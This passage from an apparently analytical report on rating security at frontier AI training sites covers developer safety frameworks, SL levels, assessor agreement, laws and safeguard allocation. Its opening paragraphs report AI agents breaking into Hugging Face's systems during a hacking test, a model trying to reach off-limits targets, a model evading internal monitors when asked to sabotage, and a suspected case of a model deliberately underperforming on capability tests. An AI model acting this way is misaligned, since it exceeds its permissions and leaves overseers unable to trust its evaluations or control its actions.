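Many of the measures are meant to contain the model itself. Weeks earlier, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to harden its infrastructure, and held back one large run until 28 August. OpenAI later simulated the same kind of test with tempting targets nearby. Astra never tried to reach them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests.

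OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. Monitoring is one of the safeguards the Critical rating called for, and it may work less well on the models that need it most.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as rating the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement, a level no earlier OpenAI release had reached in that last category. thezvi suggests that cybersecurity may need a level above Critical. Without one, a model could become far better at hacking without crossing another threshold that would prompt OpenAI to strengthen its sites.

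The biology results show how unreliable capability testing can be. In OpenAI's high-level tests, the model scored slightly lower than the earlier Astra, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. This is unconfirmed, but Bengio and colleagues had already warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If that happened, the model would get the protection meant for a less capable one.

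### What each threshold calls for

The table compares the policies of five developers. It covers Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the April 2025 framework that OpenAI used to rate Astra, and the 2025 versions of the other three.

| Developer | Ability that triggers protection | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Company plan: its existing "ASL-3" protections. Advice to industry: precautions against opportunistic theft |
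| Anthropic | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Company plan: at least ASL-3. Advice to industry: roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic | Automating AI research, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Company plan: ambitious security research and close internal monitoring. Advice to industry: roughly SL4 |
| OpenAI | High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Security controls |
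| OpenAI | Critical in any of these | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Significant help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks | Roughly SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Greatly accelerating AI research | Roughly SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automating AI research | Roughly SL4 |
| Meta | Making a catastrophic outcome possible that would otherwise be out of reach | Access for a few experts only, with protection against theft as far as is feasible and commercially practicable |
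| xAI | No separate threshold | Enough to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the lowest threshold, Anthropic expects to follow its own recommendation. At the next one, it recommends roughly SL4 for the industry but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. An earlier version of the policy described the ASL-3 security standard as protection against theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic's unilateral promise therefore doesn't cover attacks by a state's intelligence service, which SL4 is meant to withstand.

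Even the advice to reach SL4 depends on who is likely to steal the model. Anthropic says developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, and that members of such a regime need not treat each other as threats. If the leading states all joined, the recommended protection could fall even if the model stayed the same. Lowering it is reasonable only if the regime can catch members that steal anyway, because their partners' sites would be less well guarded.

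For models that automate research, Anthropic also advises guarding against insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive, whom few security plans treat as a possible attacker.

Thresholds with similar names can require very different levels of capability. ailabwatch reports that OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is equivalent to giving every researcher at the company a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold requires either models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. If AI would normally advance by a factor of nine in a year, doubling the pace would mean a factor of 81, because two years' progress would happen in one. GPT-6.2 Astra has passed OpenAI's threshold, but an equally capable model at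 Anthropic might not have passed Anthropic's.

Anthropic has also raised its own threshold. The previous version of its policy set it at a model that could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher or greatly speed up progress. In the current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

Google DeepMind asked for only roughly SL2 at its weapons threshold, reasoning that the amateurs who would gain most from a model's help have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. That is true, but a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them, or an employee could leak them, and then amateurs could get a copy. The case for SL2 therefore depends on how likely thieves are to share what they steal, which a test of the model can't show.

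Google DeepMind set the security level for models that can fully automate AI research at roughly SL4, but made its own adoption depend on whether the rest of the field did the same. So neither it nor Anthropic has promised to have SL4 when its models reach that point regardless of what other developers do.

### How the frameworks score

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, compared the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score.

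Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have improved a lot by copying their rivals.

The risk treatment part of the assessment covers security against theft, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that a model is safe. The median score for risk treatment was 21%, and the best practices combined reached 54%. No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would accept. This affects security because a developer that has not said what likelihood of theft it can tolerate has no clear basis for choosing SL3 over SL4.

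Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation, and that companies often say they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. This wording lets a company respond to surprises, but outsiders can't predict what it will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitment.

The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with excellent security and a short policy would score badly. They depend more on whether a commitment is present than on how good it is. Siméon Campos co-wrote the study and also led the earlier paper that supplied its scoring criteria, and different criteria could rank the companies differently. Anthropic's 34% refers to a policy it has since replaced. The company brought five versions into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026 alone.

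### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or insiders. The law lets each developer choose its own level of security. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

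This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment such as "we will take appropriate precautions" is almost impossible to break, unlike a specific one such as "we will withstand criminal groups." The fine is also small compared with the tens of millions of dollars that training a leading model already cost in 2023.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more useful to an assessor because it requires signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatories expect, given their models' current and expected capabilities. Signatories must then protect the weights against those attackers until they publish or securely delete the weights.

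The Code still leaves the developer to judge whether to expect an attack by a state. But once the developer has put its judgment in writing, an assessor can compare it with the model's abilities and with what other developers have written. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to address both the Californian law and the EU Code, has a section on security risk and sorts risks into four groups: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

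### When the model is ready before the site

Capability tests are run on the model itself, so its weights exist before the developer knows what security level they need. If a developer trains a model at an SL2 site and then finds that the model needs SL4, the weights have already spent months with too little protection.

Models can also reach the next capability threshold sooner than a developer can build a new isolated site. OpenAI deployed its first model with High cybersecurity capabilities in February 2026 and confirmed its first Critical one on 1 September, less than seven months later. Even if OpenAI had started building an isolated site the day it deployed the February model, and the site had taken no longer to build than an ordinary data centre, it would have opened between August 2027 and February 2029.

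A developer can delay a model while it improves security. OpenAI did so for several weeks, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it linked the need for stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face incident, Astra's abilities and its own rapid research progress. A few weeks is enough time to encrypt files, close network connections and restrict access, but far too little to construct a shielded building, vet hundreds of people to guard against a foreign intelligence service or add new features to a chip. Those measures would take years, and no company has shown that it would delay a model that long.

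It is better to rate the site before training starts, based on what the developer expects the model to be able to do. Suppose tests on smaller models suggest a 30% chance that the next model trained at A will need SL4. The owner could insist on SL4 from the first day, or train at SL3 and test every saved version, stopping if one comes close to the threshold. Starting at SL3 is cheaper, but a thief may get a nearly finished model. In either case, the owner should start early on any protections that take years to put in place, as the SL5 Task Force recommends for buildings and chips.

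Preparing early will sometimes waste money, because the expected capability may not appear. The spending is easier to justify if the safeguard would also protect later models. A secure building, for example, will probably outlast several generations of models.

### When a similar model is already public

Keeping a model secret prevents less harm when anyone can download one that does the same things. Suppose criminals with a stolen model could cause 100 units of harm a year, but could already cause 70 with the best public one. The theft would add 30 units a year. If public models catch up after six months, the theft adds about 15 units in total, and a developer might do more good by spending its security budget elsewhere.

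The EU Code exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

But a comparison between a secret model and public ones has to cover the dangerous ability itself. A public model may write software as well as a secret one and still be much worse at designing a pathogen. For the most severe harms, a short lead over public models can justify strong protection, since six months may be enough to prepare an attack whose effects nobody can reverse.

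The argument that public models reduce the need for security also applies only to theft. If a hospital depends on a model, tampering with it endangers patients just as much when a better model is free to download. An owner who accepts the argument should relax only the rules on copying the weights, and keep those that stop people from changing the weights or shutting down the service.

### When rivals protect their models less

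Anthropic's commitment was stronger until 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic now says it cannot commit alone to what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

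An invented example shows how much of this is true for theft. Five developers have equally dangerous models, and thieves have a 20% chance of success against each in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If one developer cuts its own risk to 2%, the total falls only to 60%, and it may fall by even less if the thieves turn to the other four developers. If all five cut their risk to 2%, the total falls to 10%.

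The example assumes that all five models are equally dangerous, but one frontier model is often ahead of the others. If four of the models are a year behind, guarding the fifth prevents most of the additional harm a thief could cause. Anthropic accepts this point. It commits to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

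Its general argument is also about pausing development, but protecting weights doesn't always require a pause. A developer can encrypt its files and monitor its staff more closely while it continues training. It has a selfish reason to do so, because a rival that steals the model benefits from the work without paying for it. The argument is stronger for SL4, which could slow research and may require government help.

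OpenAI has a similar exception. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure their risk against one another, standards can fall at all of them. Each company could point to the others instead of explaining why the resulting level of risk was safe.

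Both companies say that shared rules would help. Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards that define good evidence and set baselines for technical safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Until such rules exist, each company decides for itself whether to go ahead. Anthropic has made it a little harder to justify going ahead by pointing to the risk from rivals' models. If that risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust that oversees the company must now approve it as well as the chief executive.

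## Checking ratings and keeping them comparable

Developers that decide how much protection a model needs often also judge whether they have provided it. For anyone else to rely on a rating, an assessor has to check which safeguards are actually in place, and each grade has to mean the same thing at every site, regardless of who assigns it.

### How an assessor checks a site

Suppose a training site called Maple claims SL3 protection. Part of the claim is that no employee can copy the model's weights without a second person's approval.

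The assessor can start by reading the written policy, the list of people with access and the settings of the approval software. This is cheap and covers the whole site, but it shows only what the owner believes about the site. If a researcher left a copy of the weights on a test cluster, the access list for the main storage will not reveal it.

During an inspection, the assessor can ask an engineer to try to make a copy alone, interview staff, and compare the submitted plans with what people do. But the assessor sees only part of the site on one day, and the owner often knows the date in advance. The assessor also can't tell by walking past a server whether someone has tampered with its *firmware*, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware.

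The owner can also hire attackers to try to steal the weights. A successful theft shows that the safeguard failed, but failed attempts are weaker evidence that it works. Suppose the hired team is as good as the attackers Maple fears, and its attempts are independent. After ten straight failures, the chance of success per attempt could still be 26%, because a team with that chance would fail ten times in a row about once in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, the assessor would need to see 14 straight failures to support RAND's lowest feasibility score, which covers chances of up to 20%. Nobody can hire the equivalent of an OC5 operation, with its thousand people and years of preparation, so an SL5 claim has to rest partly on argument.

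In continuous measurement, software records each use of the weights and constantly scans for weaknesses, so it can catch lapses between inspections. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) argue that AI sites need continuous measurement because their models and data change too often for point-in-time audits. But the software can measure only what is connected to it, and an intruder who controls the management system may be able to alter the records.

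The scanner may also miss flaws. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes independent tests of the scanners that the payment card industry uses to check companies' security. Some scanners did not consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

An owner's own security assessment is the weakest evidence for a rating. US health regulators at first relied mainly on self-assessments to check whether hospitals and insurers were protecting patient records. When they began auditing a sample, they found widespread violations. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found some without basic measures such as a second login step. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

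Auditing every health organisation is hard because there are more than a million of them and, at one point, there were only 60 investigators. There are few frontier developers, so an assessor could examine each one closely.

A rating should record how the assessor checked each safeguard. Otherwise, "SL3" could mean that Maple has the right documents or that it has withstood two years of test attacks.

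### What NIST's draft covers

An assessor also needs a list of things to check. NIST published its draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson started from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers and divided an AI data centre's computing environment into four zones:

- **Computing zone:** the chips that train and run models, and the fast networks between them.
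- **Data storage zone:** training data, finished models and other files.
- **Access zone:** the entry point for users, administrators and outside data, including a gateway that receives requests to the models.
- **Management zone:** the tools with which staff configure the machines, watch for attacks and check that the site follows its rules.

The threats include theft of models and data, poisoned training data, tampered hardware and software, and requests designed to overload a service. Customers may break into another customer's share of a machine, or copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as potential insiders, alongside employees and contractors. They also warn that some defective chips pass factory tests and then produce wrong results without any error message. An assessor may struggle to tell sabotage from such a fault.

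The draft does not cover the site's perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain or the staff. NIST plans to cover these in related work. The draft lists insiders and tampered parts as threats, but vetting employees and suppliers is outside its scope.

These exclusions are easy to miss because Guo and Tomlinson use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment. An owner could truthfully claim to follow NIST's advice on AI data centres while having a broken fence and no protection for the cooling plant. The drone strikes in the Gulf also fall outside the draft's scope. The draft offers general recommendations without grades or detailed controls, so an assessor can use it to decide where to look but not whether Maple has reached SL3.

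### Gaps in existing standards

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a frontier training site. The standards include NIST's SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a common basis for auditing service companies. The main finding is that none of them was designed for AI training, although many of their requirements still apply. There are six gaps:

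1. **Internal traffic.** Ordinary defences concentrate on data entering and leaving a site, but most of the traffic in a training cluster is between its own chips.
2. **Management systems.** An intruder who takes over the tools that control the machines can spread through the whole cluster.
3. **Hardware and firmware.** A site depends on many specialised parts from few suppliers, so buyers have little power to demand better security.
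4. **Checkpoints.** These saved versions of a model let a run resume after a failure, but each is also a portable copy of the model.
5. **Detection and response.** The usual monitoring tools may be too slow for the volume of data, and stopping to investigate wastes expensive computing time.
6. **Physical security.** Few standards outside classified work ask for enough protection against signals leaking from equipment.

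The fourth gap could lead two careful assessors to disagree when applying the same standard. One might treat checkpoint storage as a backup system and accept ordinary protection, while the other might consider it a store of model weights and fail the site.

The foundation recommends keeping a proven standard such as SP 800-53 and adding requirements specific to AI. Thiergart and colleagues took this approach in the draft SL5 standard, which had 43 controls in ten families by June 2026. A European specification, TS 104 033, also covers AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. With several documents to choose from, two sites could both pass audits against different requirements.

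### Who does the checking

Mitch and colleagues, a team at RAND, studied seven US programmes that make organisations follow security rules, in fields from nuclear power to card payments. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They then outlined four models for AI and judged the likely results:

| Model | Checks | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
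|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforced by a government body | Inspections, audits, government test attacks | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval for developers that serve federal agencies | Outside assessor, regular scans | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Outside assessor, regular scans | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | None required | Low | Low | Light |

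The government model would add two sources of evidence. Official teams that already test defence contractors could attack the most important sites, and they would probably come closer to a hostile state's abilities than most commercial testers do. The law would also protect employees who report violations, which matters because an employee may be the only person who knows, for example, about the forgotten copy on Maple's test cluster.

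Industry schemes can work, as the payment card rules show, but their organisers have trouble making members comply. The US electricity industry ran voluntary reliability standards for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005.

The grades in the table are informed judgements. Little is public about the security of the organisations in the seven programmes, so Mitch and colleagues could not establish which programme worked best. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI developers.

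The choice of model also affects which sites people can compare. A law could put every high-risk developer on one scale. The two voluntary schemes would leave some developers without a rating, possibly including those with the weakest security, which have the most to lose from an inspection.

### Estimates of present security levels

Without public audits, outsiders have to estimate what level developers have reached. In *Security*, a May talk, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier developers at the end of SL2 and moving into SL3. A few of the most advanced might have been starting on SL4, while some still seemed much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force but called this a personal estimate that was "not publicly stated anywhere".

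The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. In July 2026, RAND wrote more cautiously that most developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judges individual companies by their public statements. Its author guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2 and finds Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible, but considers xAI's claim to be protected against non-state thieves very implausible.

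These estimates put most developers at SL2 or SL3, well below what RAND thinks a site needs to stop a state attacker. That range is wide, because the step from SL2 to SL3 is the largest on the scale. The estimates made in 2026 are a little higher than Thiergart's, which could reflect better security or a more generous reading of SL3. All of the estimates describe whole companies, although a developer's best and worst sites may be two levels apart.

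### Measuring agreement

Suppose two assessors each sort the same ten sites into three tiers. Both put three sites in the top tier, four in the middle and three in the bottom, and they agree on seven:

| | Second assessor: top | Second: middle | Second: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: top** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **First: middle** | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **First: bottom** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

They would agree on some sites even if they handed out these grades at random. The chance that both put a given site in the top tier would be 0.3 × 0.3, and the same goes for the bottom tier. For the middle tier it would be 0.4 × 0.4. The expected agreement is therefore

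0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.34

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining possible agreement the assessors achieved. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*) = (0.70 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.55

These assessors' kappa was just over 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

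Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, but confusing the top tier with the bottom is worse than confusing neighbouring tiers. In this example, the two assessors must have put one site in opposite tiers, top and bottom, because no other pattern gives seven agreements with these totals. A weighted kappa that counts a two-tier disagreement double is about 0.52, though both versions understate how much that disagreement matters to the site's owner.

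Kappa is also imprecise when there are few sites. If the assessors had agreed on eight sites instead of seven, kappa would have been 0.70 instead of 0.55. A rough 95% confidence interval around 0.55 runs from 0.12 to 0.98, and there may not be enough frontier sites in the world to narrow it much.

Kappa also depends on how the sites are spread across the tiers. Suppose each assessor puts nine of the ten sites in the bottom tier and one in the top, but they choose different sites for the top. They agree on eight of the ten sites, but chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is about −0.11. Anyone who publishes a kappa should therefore publish the full table with it.

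High agreement does not mean that the ratings are right. Two inspectors whose checklist leaves out drones will both overlook them.

Some disagreement comes from the wording of the requirements. Mitch and colleagues distinguish rules that prescribe a measure, such as a particular kind of encryption, from rules that require a result, such as preventing a state from stealing the weights. Assessors can usually agree on whether the encryption is in place, but judging whether a state could steal the weights involves opinion at every step. Prescribed measures can be wrong for a site, though. A perimeter fence, for example, makes little sense for a university laboratory in the middle of an open campus, where locks on the building would do more good.

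### When agencies ask different questions

The US government has tried to compare security assessments across thousands of sites. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined ten assessment tools used or required by parts of the Department of Homeland Security. In the three years the report covers, officials made more than 5,300 assessments and up to 7,600 owners had to assess their own sites.

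The tools were too different for the department to combine their results. One for rail bridges had 17 questions, and one for transit systems had 205. All ten covered perimeter security and deliberate attacks, but four left out cybersecurity and eight did not consider the full range of hazards, including hurricanes and earthquakes. GAO counted a subject as covered if a tool had even one question about it, so the real gaps were probably larger.

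Even tools that covered the same subject had different questions about it. A general survey had more than 20 questions on guards, including their training and equipment. The rail tool had one, about whether employees were present, and it was unclear whether "employees" meant guards or any staff. Under "inventory control", the tool for chemical sites had over a dozen questions about products and quantities. The tool for federal buildings had two, both about getting keys back from people who had left.

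"Adequate inventory control" could describe both a site that had accounted for every barrel of a dangerous chemical and a site that had collected its old keys. Assessors of AI sites could have the same problem with "access control", which could refer to who can enter a building or who can access the model's weights.

Officials collected owners' answers about the vulnerability of chemical sites but left them out of the early risk tiers. They did so because the department had not checked the answers, and officials had noticed that some owners overstated their weaknesses while others understated them.

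National guidance already required methods to be reproducible, so that different analysts would get comparable results. But the department had not told its own offices what a full assessment should include. By September 2016, a working group had agreed on six common subjects and how much detail to collect on each. Officials also catalogued 50 tools from several agencies and had a draft paper on common guidance by June 2020, but GAO eventually closed its recommendation for government-wide guidance as not implemented. The department had pointed out that it could not force other agencies to follow its guidance.

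Ten years after its first study, GAO found a related problem in assessments of the risks from using AI in industries such as water and energy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviewed 17 of these assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector. None fully evaluated the level of risk, because none had a measure that combined how likely an event was with how much harm it would do, so nobody could use them to rank risks across sectors. Agencies had only 90 days, and the department's instructions did not ask for everything GAO considered necessary. In February 2026, the department expected to finish correcting those instructions by the end of March 2027.

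GAO's findings show that a common vocabulary is not enough to make assessments comparable. GAO compared only questions and methods, so the findings don't show how often two assessors would disagree about the same AI site. They also show that organisations can agree on questions more easily before each has built its own tool. Mitch and colleagues note that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already draw on different standards.

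### Sites that are hard to compare

Even a shared set of questions can produce misleading comparisons between sites with different owners, uses or locations.

**Owned and rented sites.** A developer that owns its data centre can show an assessor everything from the door locks to the model files. A developer that rents computing capacity may control only its own software, while the landlord controls the building, firmware and management network. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem in which users want to protect their data, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want to protect the site from both. Sharing hardware adds further risks. For example, if a chip's memory is not properly cleared, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data.

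When a developer rents a site, the assessor should rate the developer's use of it rather than the building, so two tenants in the same building could get different grades. The assessor should get evidence from both the developer and the landlord, and count a safeguard as missing if neither can show who is responsible for it. A good grade for the landlord doesn't cover the developer's other systems. Mitch and colleagues note that US agencies can use OpenAI and Anthropic models through approved cloud services, although the developers don't have to apply the full set of government controls where they build those models.

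**Training and serving.** A site that serves the public accepts requests from strangers, so the assessor should examine its gateway, its request records and its defences against people who try to copy the model through its answers. A training site may have no public gateway, but it has checkpoints, heavy internal traffic and a training run that someone could sabotage. If both were rated on a single checklist, the training site would lose points for lacking gateway records it doesn't need.

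Leaving out questions that don't apply to a site helps, but then the two totals measure different things. Comparing the sites one harm at a time works better. For example, the question "How strong would an attacker need to be to steal the weights?" applies to both sites, even if the assessor looks for the answer in different places.

Developers can connect distant data centres to train a model that is too large for any one of them. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which links sites with its own fibre-optic cables. The assessor then has to rate the links as well as the buildings. If two sites are at SL4 and a third is at SL3, but the link between them could withstand only an SL2 attacker, data on the link has only SL2 protection.

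Weights stored at three equally secure sites can also be more likely to be stolen than weights stored at one. Suppose each site holds a full copy of the weights, and thieves have an independent 5% chance of success at each site in a year. The chance that at least one theft succeeds that year is then about 14%.

The risk of interruption depends on how many sites training needs. If each site has a 5% chance of being disabled and training needs all three, the chance of a halt is also about 14%. If training can continue with any two, the chance falls to about 0.7%. Three sites can therefore be worse than one for preventing theft but better for keeping the run going. The 0.7% figure is too low if one storm or attack could disable two sites together, as happened in the Gulf.

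**Domestic and foreign sites.** If a US developer builds one data centre at home and another abroad, the risks may differ even if the locks, guards and software are the same. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) identifies several differences. The host government may have legal powers to demand data or change how the site operates. It may also gain leverage over a developer that depends on the site and cannot easily move. The site may be within reach of a regional war, which no agreement with the host can rule out.

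The danger varies with the host country, the operator and the work done at the site. Distance adds delay, so developers have a good reason to put sites that answer users' questions near those users. Training is much less tied to a location, so developers have more freedom to keep it in their home country.

Brookings plans to write papers over the nine months from August 2026 that develop a method for comparing these risks. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is funding the project, and Google has a commercial interest in where governments allow data centres. Outsiders therefore have reason to examine the method when it appears, though not to dismiss it in advance.

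In the meantime, an assessor could give one grade for the site's safeguards and another for its location. If war breaks out, the assessor can change the location grade at once without changing the safeguards grade. The assessor also has to state whose interests the location grade covers. For a hospital in Bahrain, for example, a data centre in Virginia is foreign, and the legal risk comes from US law.

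### Getting assessors to agree

A rating body could write **reference cases**, which describe invented sites and give agreed grades with explanations. New assessors would grade them before visiting a real site, and experienced ones would grade a few new cases each year to check that their standards had not drifted. The cases should include sites that are hard to grade, such as a rented cluster or three linked data centres. Reference cases don't test whether an assessor can find the facts at a real site, because the written case supplies them. Two assessors could agree on every case and still disagree about Maple because only one of them looked at the test cluster.

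**Double scoring** tests this directly. Two assessors visit the same site, grade it separately and compare results only afterwards. This is expensive, and comparing overall grades at a few sites reveals little about consistency. Comparing judgements on individual requirements reveals more. If two assessors check the SL5 draft's 43 controls at six sites, they produce 258 pairs of judgements instead of six. One misunderstanding could affect many controls, so the pairs aren't independent, but they would show which controls assessors disagree on most.

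Written reasons help resolve disagreements between assessors. If one assessor writes "checkpoint storage counts as backup" and another writes "checkpoint storage holds weights", the rating body can see that it needs to clarify the rule. If one found an unlocked door and the other did not visit that floor, the rule is fine and someone needs to check the floor again. Publishing the reasons may reveal weaknesses to attackers, so the body might publish its interpretations of the rules but keep the findings about each site secret.

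**Appeals** can correct mistakes, but owners have little reason to appeal a grade that is too generous. Suppose a rating body grades eight sites wrongly, four too harshly and four too generously. If the owners of the four harshly graded sites all appeal successfully, the number of errors falls by half, but every remaining error makes a site look more secure than it is. The body can reduce this bias by also reviewing a random sample of grades that nobody appealed. Each review should go to a different assessor from the one who set the grade, and that assessor should not know whether the owner appealed.

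**Re-rating after change** keeps a grade accurate when the conditions it describes change. An owner should have to report a more capable model, a new tenant, a link to another site, a change of ownership or a serious incident. The rating body also needs to watch for changes outside the site, such as a war or a new law. It can't send an inspector after every technical change, because hardware at the largest sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Software could track routine repairs, and inspectors could handle changes that affect who can reach the weights or how the site could fail. Grades should also expire after a fixed time, in case an owner fails to report something.

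When the rating body changes the standard, it should grade several sites under both the old and new versions. Otherwise, readers may mistake a rating change caused by a stricter or looser rule for a change in security.

### Staying just below a threshold

Fixed thresholds make it easier for assessors to agree, but the rule has to define what to measure. Suppose the top tier starts at 100 megawatts, and a site's computers draw 92 megawatts and its cooling another 18. The site reaches the top tier only if the rule includes cooling. Outsiders who estimate power from satellite images have an even harder task, since an estimate of 90 megawatts could easily be wrong by more than 10.

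A threshold also gives owners a reason to stay just below it. The law that Mitch and colleagues outline would sort developers by how much computing they use to train their models. Above 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need defences against states, regular audits and government test attacks. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶, it would need only basic measures and a yearly audit. A developer planning a run of 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations could avoid the stricter rules by using 2% less computing, which would hardly change what the model could do.

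This argument rests on incentives, not on a documented case of an AI developer doing it. A regulator could look for signs of it by counting the sites just below and just above the line. Suppose there are 12 sites between 90 and 100 megawatts but only three between 100 and 110. If a site were equally likely to fall on either side, at least 12 of the 15 would be below the line only about 2% of the time. The pattern could still have an innocent explanation, such as a power company that sells connections of up to 100 megawatts.

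Regulators can make avoidance harder by counting linked sites together, so that an owner gains nothing by splitting a campus. They can also use several tests and put a site in the top tier if it meets any of them, so that a small site with a highly capable model would qualify despite its low power use. Random inspections of sites below the threshold would make staying there less attractive, especially if the assessor could raise a site's tier and explain why.

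Each use of judgement brings back some of the disagreement that the threshold removed. As a compromise, a regulator could apply the threshold automatically to sites far from it and have two assessors examine sites near it, for example those between 80 and 120 megawatts. Some owners might then keep their sites at 79 megawatts to avoid being examined. The regulator can weaken that incentive by making the requirements increase with power capacity in small steps instead of one large one, so that an owner saves very little by giving up a few megawatts.

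## Turning ratings into an allocation of safeguards

An owner with reliable ratings still has to decide where to put the next guard, encryption device or spare generator. The value of a safeguard depends on how much loss it prevents at a site per dollar spent. The rating shows only how much is at stake there, so protecting the highest-rated site first can waste money.

### Loss prevented per unit spent

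Suppose an owner has three sites and can install at most one safeguard at each:

| Site | Loss if an attack succeeds | Chance of success, unprotected | Chance with safeguard | Expected loss per attack, unprotected | With safeguard | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Q | 60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| R | 40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 24 | 8 | 16 |

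The owner can afford two safeguards. A successful attack on P would cause the largest loss, but P is already fairly secure and its safeguard would add little protection. If attacks are equally likely everywhere, the owner should protect Q and R, which would prevent 28 units of loss, compared with 17 for P and Q.

P's safeguard becomes better value than Q's once attacks on P are more than 2.4 times as likely as attacks on Q.

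The best allocation also depends on the price of the safeguards. Suppose they cost $1 million at P, $2 million at Q and $4 million at R, so that they prevent 5, 6 and 4 units per million dollars. An owner with $4 million should now protect P and Q, which prevents 17 units for $3 million, instead of spending all $4 million at R to prevent 16.

### Attackers who choose their target

A spy agency can study all three sites before it picks one. Suppose the attacker always picks the site where the owner's expected loss is highest:

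| Sites protected | P | Q | R | Loss at the attacker's best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Q and R | 30 | 18 | 8 | 30 |
| P and R | 25 | 30 | 8 | 30 |
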